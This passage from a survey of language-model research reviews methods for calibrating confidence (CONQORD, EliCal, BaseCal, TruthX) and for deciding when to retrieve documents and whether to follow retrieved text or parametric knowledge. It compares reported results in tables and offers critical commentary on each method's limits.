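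The second reward favours the right order, but it also favours large gaps in confidence. With the other answers held fixed, an above-average answer earns the most at a confidence of 1, and a below-average answer earns the most at 0. This term therefore does not teach a model that a confidence of 0.7 should mean a 70% chance of being right.

Even so, ECE fell sharply in some models. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, it fell from 63 points to 19 for Llama-2 7B and from 34 to 2 for Mistral 7B. But the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was only 0.11 for Llama and 0.15 for Mistral. Mistral probably stated a confidence close to its overall accuracy of 33% for most questions, which is enough for a low ECE. For Llama-2 13B, ECE fell only from 59 points to 49, while a prompting method that required no training reached 37.

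CONQORD needs human preference data and access to the model's weights, and Tao and colleagues trained it on eight A100 graphics processors.

### Learning confidence from fewer labels

A confidence estimator that works across many subjects normally needs many questions with known answers. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called EliCal (Elicitation-Then-Calibration) that needs fewer.

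The first stage uses no correct answers. For each of 567,647 questions, the researchers measure the model's consistency-based confidence over twenty samples, then train the model to predict it from the question alone. They leave the original weights unchanged and train only small added modules and an output that produces a single number.

In the second stage, they continue training the model on 1,000 questions with known answers, this time to predict the share of the twenty sampled answers that are right. After that, the model can estimate its confidence by processing the question once, without sampling.

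The questions come from HonestyBench, which the researchers assembled from ten existing datasets. Five supply the training questions and about 38,000 test questions, and the other five supply another 33,000 test questions. HonestyBench also contains answers sampled from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B, with labels for consistency and correctness. The table gives the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Method | Questions with known answers | Datasets used in training | Other datasets |
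|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency over twenty samples | 0 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| EliCal, first stage only | 0 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Second stage only | 1,000 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| EliCal, both stages | 1,000 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Second stage only | about 560,000 | 0.862 | 0.858 |
| EliCal, both stages | about 560,000 | 0.865 | 0.858 |

With 0.18% of the labels, EliCal reached 98% of the AUROC achieved by training on all the labels without the first stage. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so it is fairer to compare improvements over guessing, and EliCal's was about 95% as large.

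EliCal's first stage uses agreement among a model's answers as its measure of confidence, so it cannot teach the model to lower its confidence in errors it repeats consistently. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions combine several facts, consistency had an AUROC of only 0.554, and the first stage alone had 0.544. The full method reached 0.821 with 1,000 labels, but most of the improvement came from the labels, since the second stage alone reached 0.762.

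The five other datasets resemble the training data, and most of their questions also come from Wikipedia. MMLU is a harder test because its questions are multiple-choice. EliCal still outperformed label-only training there, even when both methods used all the labels.

The method reduces the need for labels but does not save computation. Its first stage used more than 11 million sampled answers, although two samples per question worked as well as twenty. With 1,000 labels, this stage raised the AUROC on the training datasets by 11 points for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 5 for the larger Qwen2.5-32B.

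### Borrowing confidence from the base model

To build a chatbot, developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers people want. In *BaseCal*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the base versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 were better calibrated than the post-trained versions. OLMo 2's developers publish the model at several stages of post-training, and it was worse calibrated at every stage than the base model. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on TriviaQA was 16 points after the first stage, 20 after the second and 21 after the third.

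A plausible reason is that next-token training penalizes a model when its probabilities don't match how often words occur, while post-training rewards preferred answers. Earlier studies also blame biased reward models and fine-tuning on text the base model has already seen. Tan and colleagues offer no theoretical explanation.

They use the base model to correct the confidence in two ways. In the re-evaluation variant, the post-trained model writes an answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens, given the question. This takes an extra pass through a second model of the same size.

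The projection variant avoids most of that overhead. The researchers run both models on the same text and train a linear function that converts the post-trained model's final internal state into the base model's. The base model's output layer then turns the converted state into probabilities. Both variants need the base model's weights but no labelled answers. The table shows ECE in points for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct.

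| Method | Needs labels | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own token probabilities | No | 17.3 | 45.3 | 52.6 | 10.7 |
| Verbalized confidence | No | 17.7 | 26.9 | 36.0 | 20.1 |
| BaseCal, projection | No | 3.9 | 24.9 | 31.3 | 3.4 |
| BaseCal, re-evaluation | No | 3.1 | 24.6 | 29.6 | 3.8 |
| Temperature scaling | Yes | 2.3 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 3.1 |

Across three models and five datasets, re-evaluation had an average ECE of 16.4 points, compared with 28.7 for verbalized confidence, the best label-free baseline on average. This is the 42.90% relative reduction that the paper highlights. Projection averaged 18.6 points, a relative reduction of 35.32%. Re-evaluation's reduction is about 30% when it is compared with the best label-free baseline for each model and dataset.

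Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities by one number fitted to labelled answers, was much better on Natural Questions and SQuAD but transferred poorly. Fitting it on one dataset and using it on another raised ECE by about 9 points on average for Llama 3.1, while the projection did about equally well on new datasets.

BaseCal may not suit models that reason at length. Tan and colleagues tested it mainly on short factual answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested confidence from the base model on five Qwen3 reasoning models, using mathematics and factual questions, and found that it performed worse than self-consistency for every model and dataset.

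### Confidence in an answer and confidence in a model

These methods differ in what they estimate. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes response calibration, which concerns whether one particular answer is right, from capability calibration, which concerns how often the model would be right if it answered the same question many times. Yang and Wu work at the Taiwanese company Appier.

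Suppose that a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time. A confidence of 0.7 describes its capability perfectly, but any single answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), so 0.7 is always some distance from the truth. The researchers measure this distance with the Brier score, the average squared difference, and prove that

capability error = expected response error − average of μ(1 − μ)

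where μ is the model's chance of answering a question correctly. In the example, the expected response error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Since μ(1 − μ) is also 0.21, the capability error is zero.

C3, CONQORD and BaseCal assess a particular answer, which is what a user needs when deciding whether to believe it. Capability is more useful for decisions a system makes before answering, such as whether to search for documents or how many attempts to make. EliCal's second stage trains the model to predict capability, but the AUROC in the table measures how well that prediction separates right from wrong single answers. The early probe also takes only the question as input, but it is trained on one answer per question.

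Yang and colleagues showed that whether a model gets a single answer right can differ greatly from its capability over many attempts. They predicted the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a mathematics problem would succeed. For Qwen3-8B, predictions based on whether a single sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.01 for a simple probe trained to predict capability.

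They also found that the best method depends on the model. On TriviaQA, the probe had a much lower capability error than verbalized confidence for Olmo-3-7B (0.11 against 0.27) and Qwen3-8B (0.12 against 0.25). For OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the errors were close (0.10 against 0.12). After the researchers adjusted the stated confidences using labelled data, verbalized confidence did better for that model, with an error of 0.08.

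### Why better calibration does not make answers more accurate

Calibration brings a system's confidence closer to its actual accuracy but does not give the model new knowledge. C3 and BaseCal leave the original answers unchanged. CONQORD changes the model's weights, but Llama-2 7B answered 23.87% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly both before and after training, while its expected calibration error fell by 45 points. Zephyr 7B became better calibrated on the same questions, but its accuracy fell from 42% to 37%.

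Better confidence estimates help only if someone acts on them, for example by withholding doubtful answers. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the model was right on 45, including 40 of the 75 it marked "certain". Withholding the other 25 answers would raise accuracy among the answers given from 45% to 53%, but the user would get 40 right answers instead of 45. Withholding answers improves accuracy only if the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones.

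Tan and colleagues tested this use of BaseCal by keeping only answers above a confidence threshold. At every threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the answers kept were more accurate with the projection than with the model's own probabilities. Part of the gain probably comes from answering less often, since correcting overconfidence leaves fewer answers above a given threshold.

### Changing the answers themselves

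A model can give a false answer even when it has learned the correct one. Zhang, Yu and Feng (2024), in *TruthX*, from another laboratory at ICT, tried to correct such answers by changing the model's internal states:

1. They process a true and a false answer to the same question and record the states for words that appear in both, so that the difference depends less on wording.
2. They train a network to split these states into one part for truthfulness and another for meaning, and to reconstruct the original states from the two.
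3. In the truthfulness part, they subtract the average for false answers from the average for true ones. The result is a direction that points from false to true.
4. As the model writes a new answer, they shift its states in this direction. The new state is x + αΔ, where x is the old state, Δ is the direction converted back into the model's own states, and α sets the strength. They do this in the ten components of the model where true and false answers are easiest to tell apart.

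With the edit, the share of truthful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat on TruthfulQA rose from 37% to 73%. The main score, which multiplies this share by the share of informative answers, rose from 32% to 65%. Across 13 models, the main score rose by about 20 points on average, with gains ranging from 2 to 34. Reversing the direction of the edit made Llama less truthful, which suggests that the direction is related to truthfulness. In the multiple-choice version, accuracy was 35% without the edit, 54% with it and 16% with the reversed edit.

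These gains transferred poorly to other kinds of questions. The researchers trained TruthX on one part of TruthfulQA and tested it on the rest, so the training and test questions were similar. On multiple-choice versions of other datasets, the same edit raised accuracy by 4.7 points on Natural Questions, 0.04 on TriviaQA and between 0.2 and 1.2 on three others. Much of the large gain on TruthfulQA may therefore come from rejecting the kind of misconception in that test.

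An edit trained on one model can also work on a closely related one. An edit trained on the base version of Llama 2 raised the chat version's multiple-choice accuracy from 35% to 46%, but one trained on Mistral 7B lowered it to 18%. A later method, *TruthFlow* (2025), generates a separate correction for each question instead of using one direction for all of them.

TruthX must be trained on pairs of true and false answers, and it needs access to the model's internal states whenever it is in use. As Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, it can bring out only what the model has already learned. The model needs an outside source for information it hasn't learned.

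## When should a model look things up, and which source does it believe when sources conflict?

A system that can search for documents needs a rule for when to search. It also needs a way to handle documents that contradict each other or what the model has learned. Researchers at ICT have worked on both problems.

### Searching only when the model is unsure

The simplest rule is to search when the model's response expresses uncertainty, but this helps only if the model then uses the search results. Ni and colleagues tested whether models do so in the same paper that measured overconfidence. They prompted Llama 2, GPT-3.5 Instruct and ChatGPT in two different ways to report their certainty, and sorted the questions into four overlapping levels of confidence. They then supplied either a document containing the right answer or a copy with the answer replaced by "Tom".

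All three models relied less on the documents as their confidence rose. With the correct documents, part of this trend comes from the measure, which counts a document as used if the new answer overlaps with it more than the old one did. Confident answers are more often right, so they already match the document and have less room to move closer to it. The test with "Tom" avoids this problem because it counts right answers that become wrong. Reliance on the documents was high overall, whether or not they contained the right answer.

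The researchers then compared searching for every question with searching only when the model was unsure. They used 500 questions from each of two datasets and one document per question. One of their prompts warned the model that it would be punished for marking a wrong answer "certain" and asked it to explain its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent on Natural Questions, with documents from a neural search engine.

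| Model | Plain prompt, never search | Plain prompt, always search | Warning prompt, never search | Warning prompt, search when unsure | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 35.2 | 53.4 | 31.6 | 49.4 | 51.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 49.6 | 53.8 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT | 46.8 | 50.6 | 53.6 | 55.6 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4 | 59.2 | 69.8 | 65.0 | 67.6 | 33.2 |

With the warning prompt, ChatGPT scored 5 points higher when it searched only when unsure than when it searched for every question, and it searched for fewer than a quarter of the questions. Most of the improvement came from the prompt, because ChatGPT with the warning prompt and no documents was already 3 points ahead of searching for every question. With the plain prompt, searching only when unsure gave 49.0%, slightly below the 50.6% for searching every time, but with only a quarter of the searches.

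Selective searching was most useful when the documents were poor. A keyword search returned a suitable top document for only 26% of the Natural Questions items. Using it every time cut ChatGPT's accuracy from 46.8% to 22.8%, while using it only when ChatGPT was unsure left accuracy at 44.8%. When the documents always contained the answer, ChatGPT did better by always reading them (80.0%) than by reading them only when unsure (64.6%, even with the warning prompt), because it was certain of many wrong answers.

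### Comparing answers across languages and models

Ding, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieve Only When It Needs*, base the decision on consistency instead of stated certainty. A model can repeat the same wrong answer in every sample, so their method, Rowen, also varies the language and the model:

1. ChatGPT reasons step by step and gives a first answer.
2. It rewrites the question in six ways and translates each version into Chinese.
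3. It answers all the English and Chinese versions. A second model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, answers the English ones.
4. ChatGPT checks whether the answers in each pair mean the same. The consistency score is the share of English–Chinese pairs that agree, plus α times the share of ChatGPT–Qwen pairs that agree, where α is a weight the researchers choose.
5. If the score is above a threshold, the first answer stands. Otherwise ChatGPT writes search queries, reads the Google results and revises its reasoning and answer.

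On TruthfulQA, a language model trained to judge truthfulness rated 59.3% of Rowen's answers truthful, compared with 47.9% for plain ChatGPT. On 500 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, which require several steps of reasoning, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 75.6%. The paper's headline improvement of 16.74% on TruthfulQA is a relative gain over a method in which several copies of a model debate. The strongest competitor in the same comparison, an uncertainty measure called LUQ, scored 55.1%, so Rowen led by about 4 points.

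Ding and colleagues also compared Rowen with other ways of triggering a search. SelfCheckGPT compares several responses from the same model. SAC³ compares answers to reworded questions in one language, and its full version also compares them with a second model's answers. All figures are percentages.

| Trigger | TruthfulQA score | Questions searched | StrategyQA accuracy | Questions searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
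| Token entropy | 52.2 | 59.0 | 72.0 | 26.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, combined version | 53.1 | 51.3 | 69.5 | 30.0 |
| SAC³, full version | 52.2 | 20.8 | 67.0 | 24.5 |
| Rowen | 59.3 | 23.0 | 75.6 | 20.0 |

The second language may explain part of Rowen's lead over SAC³, since the full version of SAC³ already uses a second model. It cannot explain the whole lead, because on TruthfulQA Rowen's model check alone scored 56.3% and its language check alone scored 57.4%, both well above SAC³. Rowen would still miss an error that ChatGPT makes in both languages and Qwen-Max shares. By the researchers' count, Rowen needs eight model calls per question on TruthfulQA, so it saves searches but not necessarily time. The main results also lack a version of Rowen that searches for every question, which would show how much the trigger contributes.

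### Independent tests of confidence-based retrieval

Dong, Qin and Shah argue in *Know Before You Fetch* (2026) that a search trigger should beat simple rules with the same search budget, such as reading one passage for a random half of the questions. In Ni and colleagues' plain-prompt results on Natural Questions with the neural search engine, searching when the model was unsure was 1 to 4 points more accurate than searching for the same number of random questions would have been. The "uncertain" labels therefore carried only a little information.

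Dong and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and measured confidence by the probability of the answer a model gave without documents. The passages came either from a small pool that was supplied with each question and usually contained the answer, or from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia passages. The table gives percentages of all questions.

| Dataset, model and source | Right with no passages | Right with five | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
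|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 8B, pool | 54.1 | 84.1 | 33.7 | 3.7 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, pool | 23.7 | 65.9 | 44.3 | 2.1 |
| MS MARCO, 8B, pool | 14.7 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 2.8 |
| TriviaQA, 8B, Wikipedia | 54.1 | 55.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 |
| Natural Questions, 8B, Wikipedia | 23.7 | 32.3 | 16.9 | 8.4 |
| TriviaQA, 32B, Wikipedia | 68.2 | 61.6 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Natural Questions, 32B, Wikipedia | 34.8 | 34.6 | 12.3 | 12.5 |

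The last two columns limit what any trigger can achieve. A perfect one would get a question right whenever the model could answer it either with or without the passages. Its lead over the better of "always search" and "never search" is therefore

maximum gain = min(share made right, share made wrong)

For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this is about 13 points with Wikipedia but about 4 with the pools. A system loses little by always reading documents if they rarely do harm.

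With an average budget of half a passage per question, allocating passages by confidence beat the best simple rule in all seven settings, by 1.0 to 7.5 points. With a budget of one passage or more, it led substantially only in two of the Wikipedia settings, by at most 5.1 points. Confidence was little better than chance at identifying questions that needed five passages rather than one.

The confidence check takes time because the model must first answer without documents. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, this took about 107 milliseconds, compared with 132 for retrieving and reading one Wikipedia passage. A trigger would therefore save time only if it skipped the search for more than 81% of questions. When Dong and colleagues gave each method the same amount of time, the confidence-based trigger still performed better in only three of the seven settings, all with Wikipedia.

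She, Deng and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* that a model's confidence fails on the medical questions that need documents most. They work at another institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, in Shanghai, and at a hospital of Fudan University. They tested Qwen2.5-32B on 500 multiple-choice questions from each of three sets. The last column gives the AUROC of the model's confidence.

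| Questions | Accuracy, no documents (%) | Accuracy, always search (%) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, US licensing exams | 72.2 | 74.6 | 0.781 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8 | 79.4 | 0.891 |
| MedXpertQA, specialist questions | 14.8 | 26.0 | 0.506 |

The paper's separate counts of questions helped and harmed imply somewhat smaller changes in accuracy. On the specialist questions, no confidence threshold did better than searching every time. Five attempts to recalibrate the confidence raised the AUROC to at most 0.507.

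Some of this failure is expected. The specialist questions have ten options, so guessing alone would get about 10% right. Many of the model's correct answers may have been lucky guesses, which no confidence measure could pick out. Lucky guesses matter less for the five newer models that She and colleagues tested with verbalized confidence, which answered 31% to 58% of a sample of specialist questions correctly, but their AUROC on those questions was still only 0.41 to 0.61. For Qwen3.7-Plus, AUROC fell from 0.87 on the licensing questions to 0.61 on the specialist ones. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 had AUROCs close to chance on the licensing questions too, so difficulty was not the only cause.

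She and colleagues recommend searching by default in medicine unless someone has tested the trigger on equally hard questions. Their results and those of Dong and colleagues favour searching by default when documents often help and rarely do harm. A trigger is more useful when the model already knows many of the answers but its search engine is unreliable.

### Choosing between two passages

Some systems ask a language model to write a background passage and put it in the prompt beside a retrieved one. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, tested which passage a model follows when the two disagree. They built the test from Natural Questions and TriviaQA:

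1. For each question, they retrieved the top Wikipedia passage and had a model write another of about the same length.
2. The model answered the question twice, using one passage each time. The researchers kept the question only if each passage contained the answer that the model had drawn from it.
3. They kept only questions for which exactly one of the two answers was right.
4. The model then received both passages in random order and answered again.

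A model that picked a passage at random would be right about half the time. The table shows how often each model was right when it had written the generated passage itself.

| Model | Natural Questions, generated passage right (%) | Natural Questions, retrieved passage right (%) | TriviaQA, generated passage right (%) | TriviaQA, retrieved passage right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 | 94.6 | 19.1 |
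| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 | 94.1 | 18.5 |
| Llama2-13B | 90.2 | 18.6 | 92.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama2-7B | 70.8 | 21.5 | 81.2 | 22.2 |

All four models usually followed the generated passage even when it was wrong. They also favoured passages written by other models, though usually less strongly.

A model might favour a generated passage because it matches what the model has learned. To test this, Tan and colleagues selected questions for which the model's answer without any passage differed from the answers in both the generated and the retrieved passage. When the retrieved passage was right, GPT-3.5 still followed its own generated passage 68% of the time and the retrieved one 13% of the time. It gave its original answer less than 1% of the time. What the model had learned was therefore not the main cause of this preference.

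Tan and colleagues found two other likely causes. The first is that generated passages resemble the question more closely than retrieved ones do. On TriviaQA, their word overlap with the question averaged 0.37, compared with 0.18 for retrieved passages, and the preference for generated passages was generally stronger where the gap was larger. This evidence is only correlational, because the researchers could not get models to write passages that answered a question without resembling it.

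The researchers tested the second cause directly. Search systems usually cut articles into pieces of fixed length, which can break off an explanation, while a generated passage is complete. When the researchers cut longer generated passages to the same length, the models' preference for them weakened. Among answers that matched one of the passages, the share matching the generated passage on Natural Questions fell from 88% to 74% for GPT-3.5 and from 80% to 61% for Llama2-13B. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's share fell less, from 82% to 78%. Cutting at the end of a sentence made little difference, so the missing content mattered more than the broken sentences.

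The models date from 2023, and the test used only one passage of each kind. If newer models have the same preference, they could base their answers on a false text written by a language model and published online, even when the search results also include an accurate one.

### When better factuality weakens the use of supplied text

The models in that experiment rarely relied on what they had learned. Methods that make a model more factual can make it do so more often, because they strengthen its parametric knowledge relative to everything else, including the prompt. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how such methods affect context-faithfulness, which means answering according to the supplied text even when it contradicts parametric knowledge.

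Each of their prompts contains false facts and a question that depends on them. In one, the false facts are that Stan Lee created the wrestling programme *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the US is German. The question is what language is official in the country where the programme creator's spouse is a citizen. The answer faithful to the prompt is German.

The researchers applied four methods to Llama2-7B-Chat. DoLa and ICD change next-token probabilities, while ITI and TruthX, the ICT method described earlier, change the model's internal states. The table gives accuracy in percent.

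| Method | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | Faithfulness, 3 examples in the prompt | Faithfulness, 10 examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.6 | 68.5 | 82.5 |
| DoLa | 32.9 | 52.3 | 62.5 |
| ICD | 46.3 | 50.1 | 60.5 |
| ITI | 37.0 | 51.9 | 65.7 |
| TruthX | 54.2 | 26.7 | 26.5 |

TruthX had the largest gain in truthfulness and by far the largest loss in faithfulness, from 82.5% to 26.5%. That is a relative fall of 67.9%. (The paper's abstract gives the largest fall as 69.7%, which does not match its tables.)

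The results do not show a consistent trade-off between faithfulness and truthfulness, because DoLa and ITI lowered faithfulness without improving this measure of truthfulness, although DoLa did improve on another version of it. Bi and colleagues also counted answers in the wrong format as unfaithful, so some of the drop may come from the model becoming worse at following prompts in general. But the methods also made tokens expressing the new facts less probable and those expressing the old facts more probable, which supports the researchers' explanation that the methods make a model rely more on its parametric knowledge.

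### Training a model to follow the text

In *Context-DPO*, joint work with Microsoft, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) tried to increase context-faithfulness directly. They first built a test called ConFiQA from facts about well-known people, places and things. GPT-4 wrote accurate descriptions, and the researchers replaced the key fact in each with a false one of the same type. ConFiQA has 6,000 questions of each of three types: those that depend on one false fact, those that require several steps with one false fact among them, and those in which every step is false.

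In one example, the text states that the English footballer Bobby Moore was American and that Željko Komšić leads the United States. The question is who the head of state of Moore's country is. The faithful answer is Komšić, and the "stubborn" answer, from parametric knowledge, is Charles III.

Context-DPO trains a model on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. For a prompt x, faithful answer w and stubborn answer l, training minimizes the average of

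−log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the faithful answer gains probability relative to the stubborn one. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the original. The table shows the percentage of faithful answers.

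| Model | One false fact, before | One false fact, after | Every step false, before | Every step false, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 61.5 | 92.3 | 38.8 | 52.7 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 35.8 | 69.7 | 21.7 | 48.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 39.3 | 78.6 | 14.1 | 46.7 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 24.0 | 74.3 | 10.0 | 54.9 |

The training also transferred to altered passages for Natural Questions, where faithfulness rose from 51–61% to 89–98%. A carefully worded prompt achieved about 70–85% of that gain without training.

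Before training, newer and larger models tended to be less faithful. GPT-4o followed the text on only 12.1% of the questions with one false fact. Bi and colleagues treat this as a weakness, but they count any response that mentions the original answer or disputes the false one as unfaithful. That includes responses that report the text's claim and point out the mistake, which many users would prefer.

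The training has the same problem. In every pair, the rejected answer is true and the preferred one is false, so the method rewards a model for suppressing correct knowledge. The researchers checked for side effects on TruthfulQA, where accuracy changed by at most about 2 points, but they gave the models no documents in that test. The result shows that the models kept their knowledge, but not whether they would use it when a document is wrong.

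Dong and colleagues (2026) found that five Wikipedia passages turned right answers into wrong ones for 8% to 16% of questions in models with no training in faithfulness. Some of this harm may have come from distracting passages rather than from models believing false ones. With the supplied pools, the figure was only 2% to 4%, and the passages corrected far more answers than they spoiled. In the medical results, documents helped greatly on specialist questions but slightly lowered performance on one of the easier sets. No fixed degree of faithfulness would suit all of these cases. The right degree also depends on the user's purpose, since someone asking what a contract says needs its wording, while someone asking for a historical date needs the correct date, even if the source gives a different one.

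### Using both sources

Two projects by Xu Shicheng and Pang Liang try to combine retrieved text with the model's own knowledge. *Unsupervised Information Refinement Training of Large Language Models for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) presents INFO-RAG, a training method developed with Tencent's WeChat AI team. The model sees several sentences from a Wikipedia article and has to complete one of them. Sometimes the text includes the full sentence, so the model can copy it. Sometimes the researchers have masked or replaced some of the informative words, and the model has to repair them. In the remaining cases they remove the sentence, so the model has to rely on related text and its own knowledge.

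This training needs no human labels. Across eleven datasets, it raised the average score of four Llama 2 models by 3 to 4 points. But randomly replaced words are probably easier to spot than a plausible false claim, so training a model to repair them may not protect it against misinformation.

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, treat each next-token prediction as a blend of the model's knowledge and the retrieved text. They express the value of the text as a benefit minus a detriment. The benefit is the difference between the text's probability distribution and the one the model predicts from its own knowledge. The detriment is the difference that remains when the model draws on the concept in the text. They interpret this remaining difference as resistance to conflicting information.

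Neither quantity needs to be calculated separately. Under the theory's assumptions and approximations, the benefit is larger when

‖p(with text) − p(text alone)‖ < ‖p(with text) − p(model alone)‖

where each p is a probability distribution over the next token. Their method, Tok-RAG, runs the model with and without the documents in parallel. Where the two versions choose different tokens, it uses this comparison to decide which to keep, so a single answer can draw on both sources. It requires no extra training, but it does need access to the model's layers and token probabilities.

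The comparison measures how closely a prediction follows the retrieved text, regardless of whether the text is true. Xu and colleagues justify the benefit term by considering a perfect retrieved text, whose distribution would be close to the truth. But a convincing false passage could also differ greatly from the model's knowledge and lead the prediction to follow it, and the rule would count this as a benefit.
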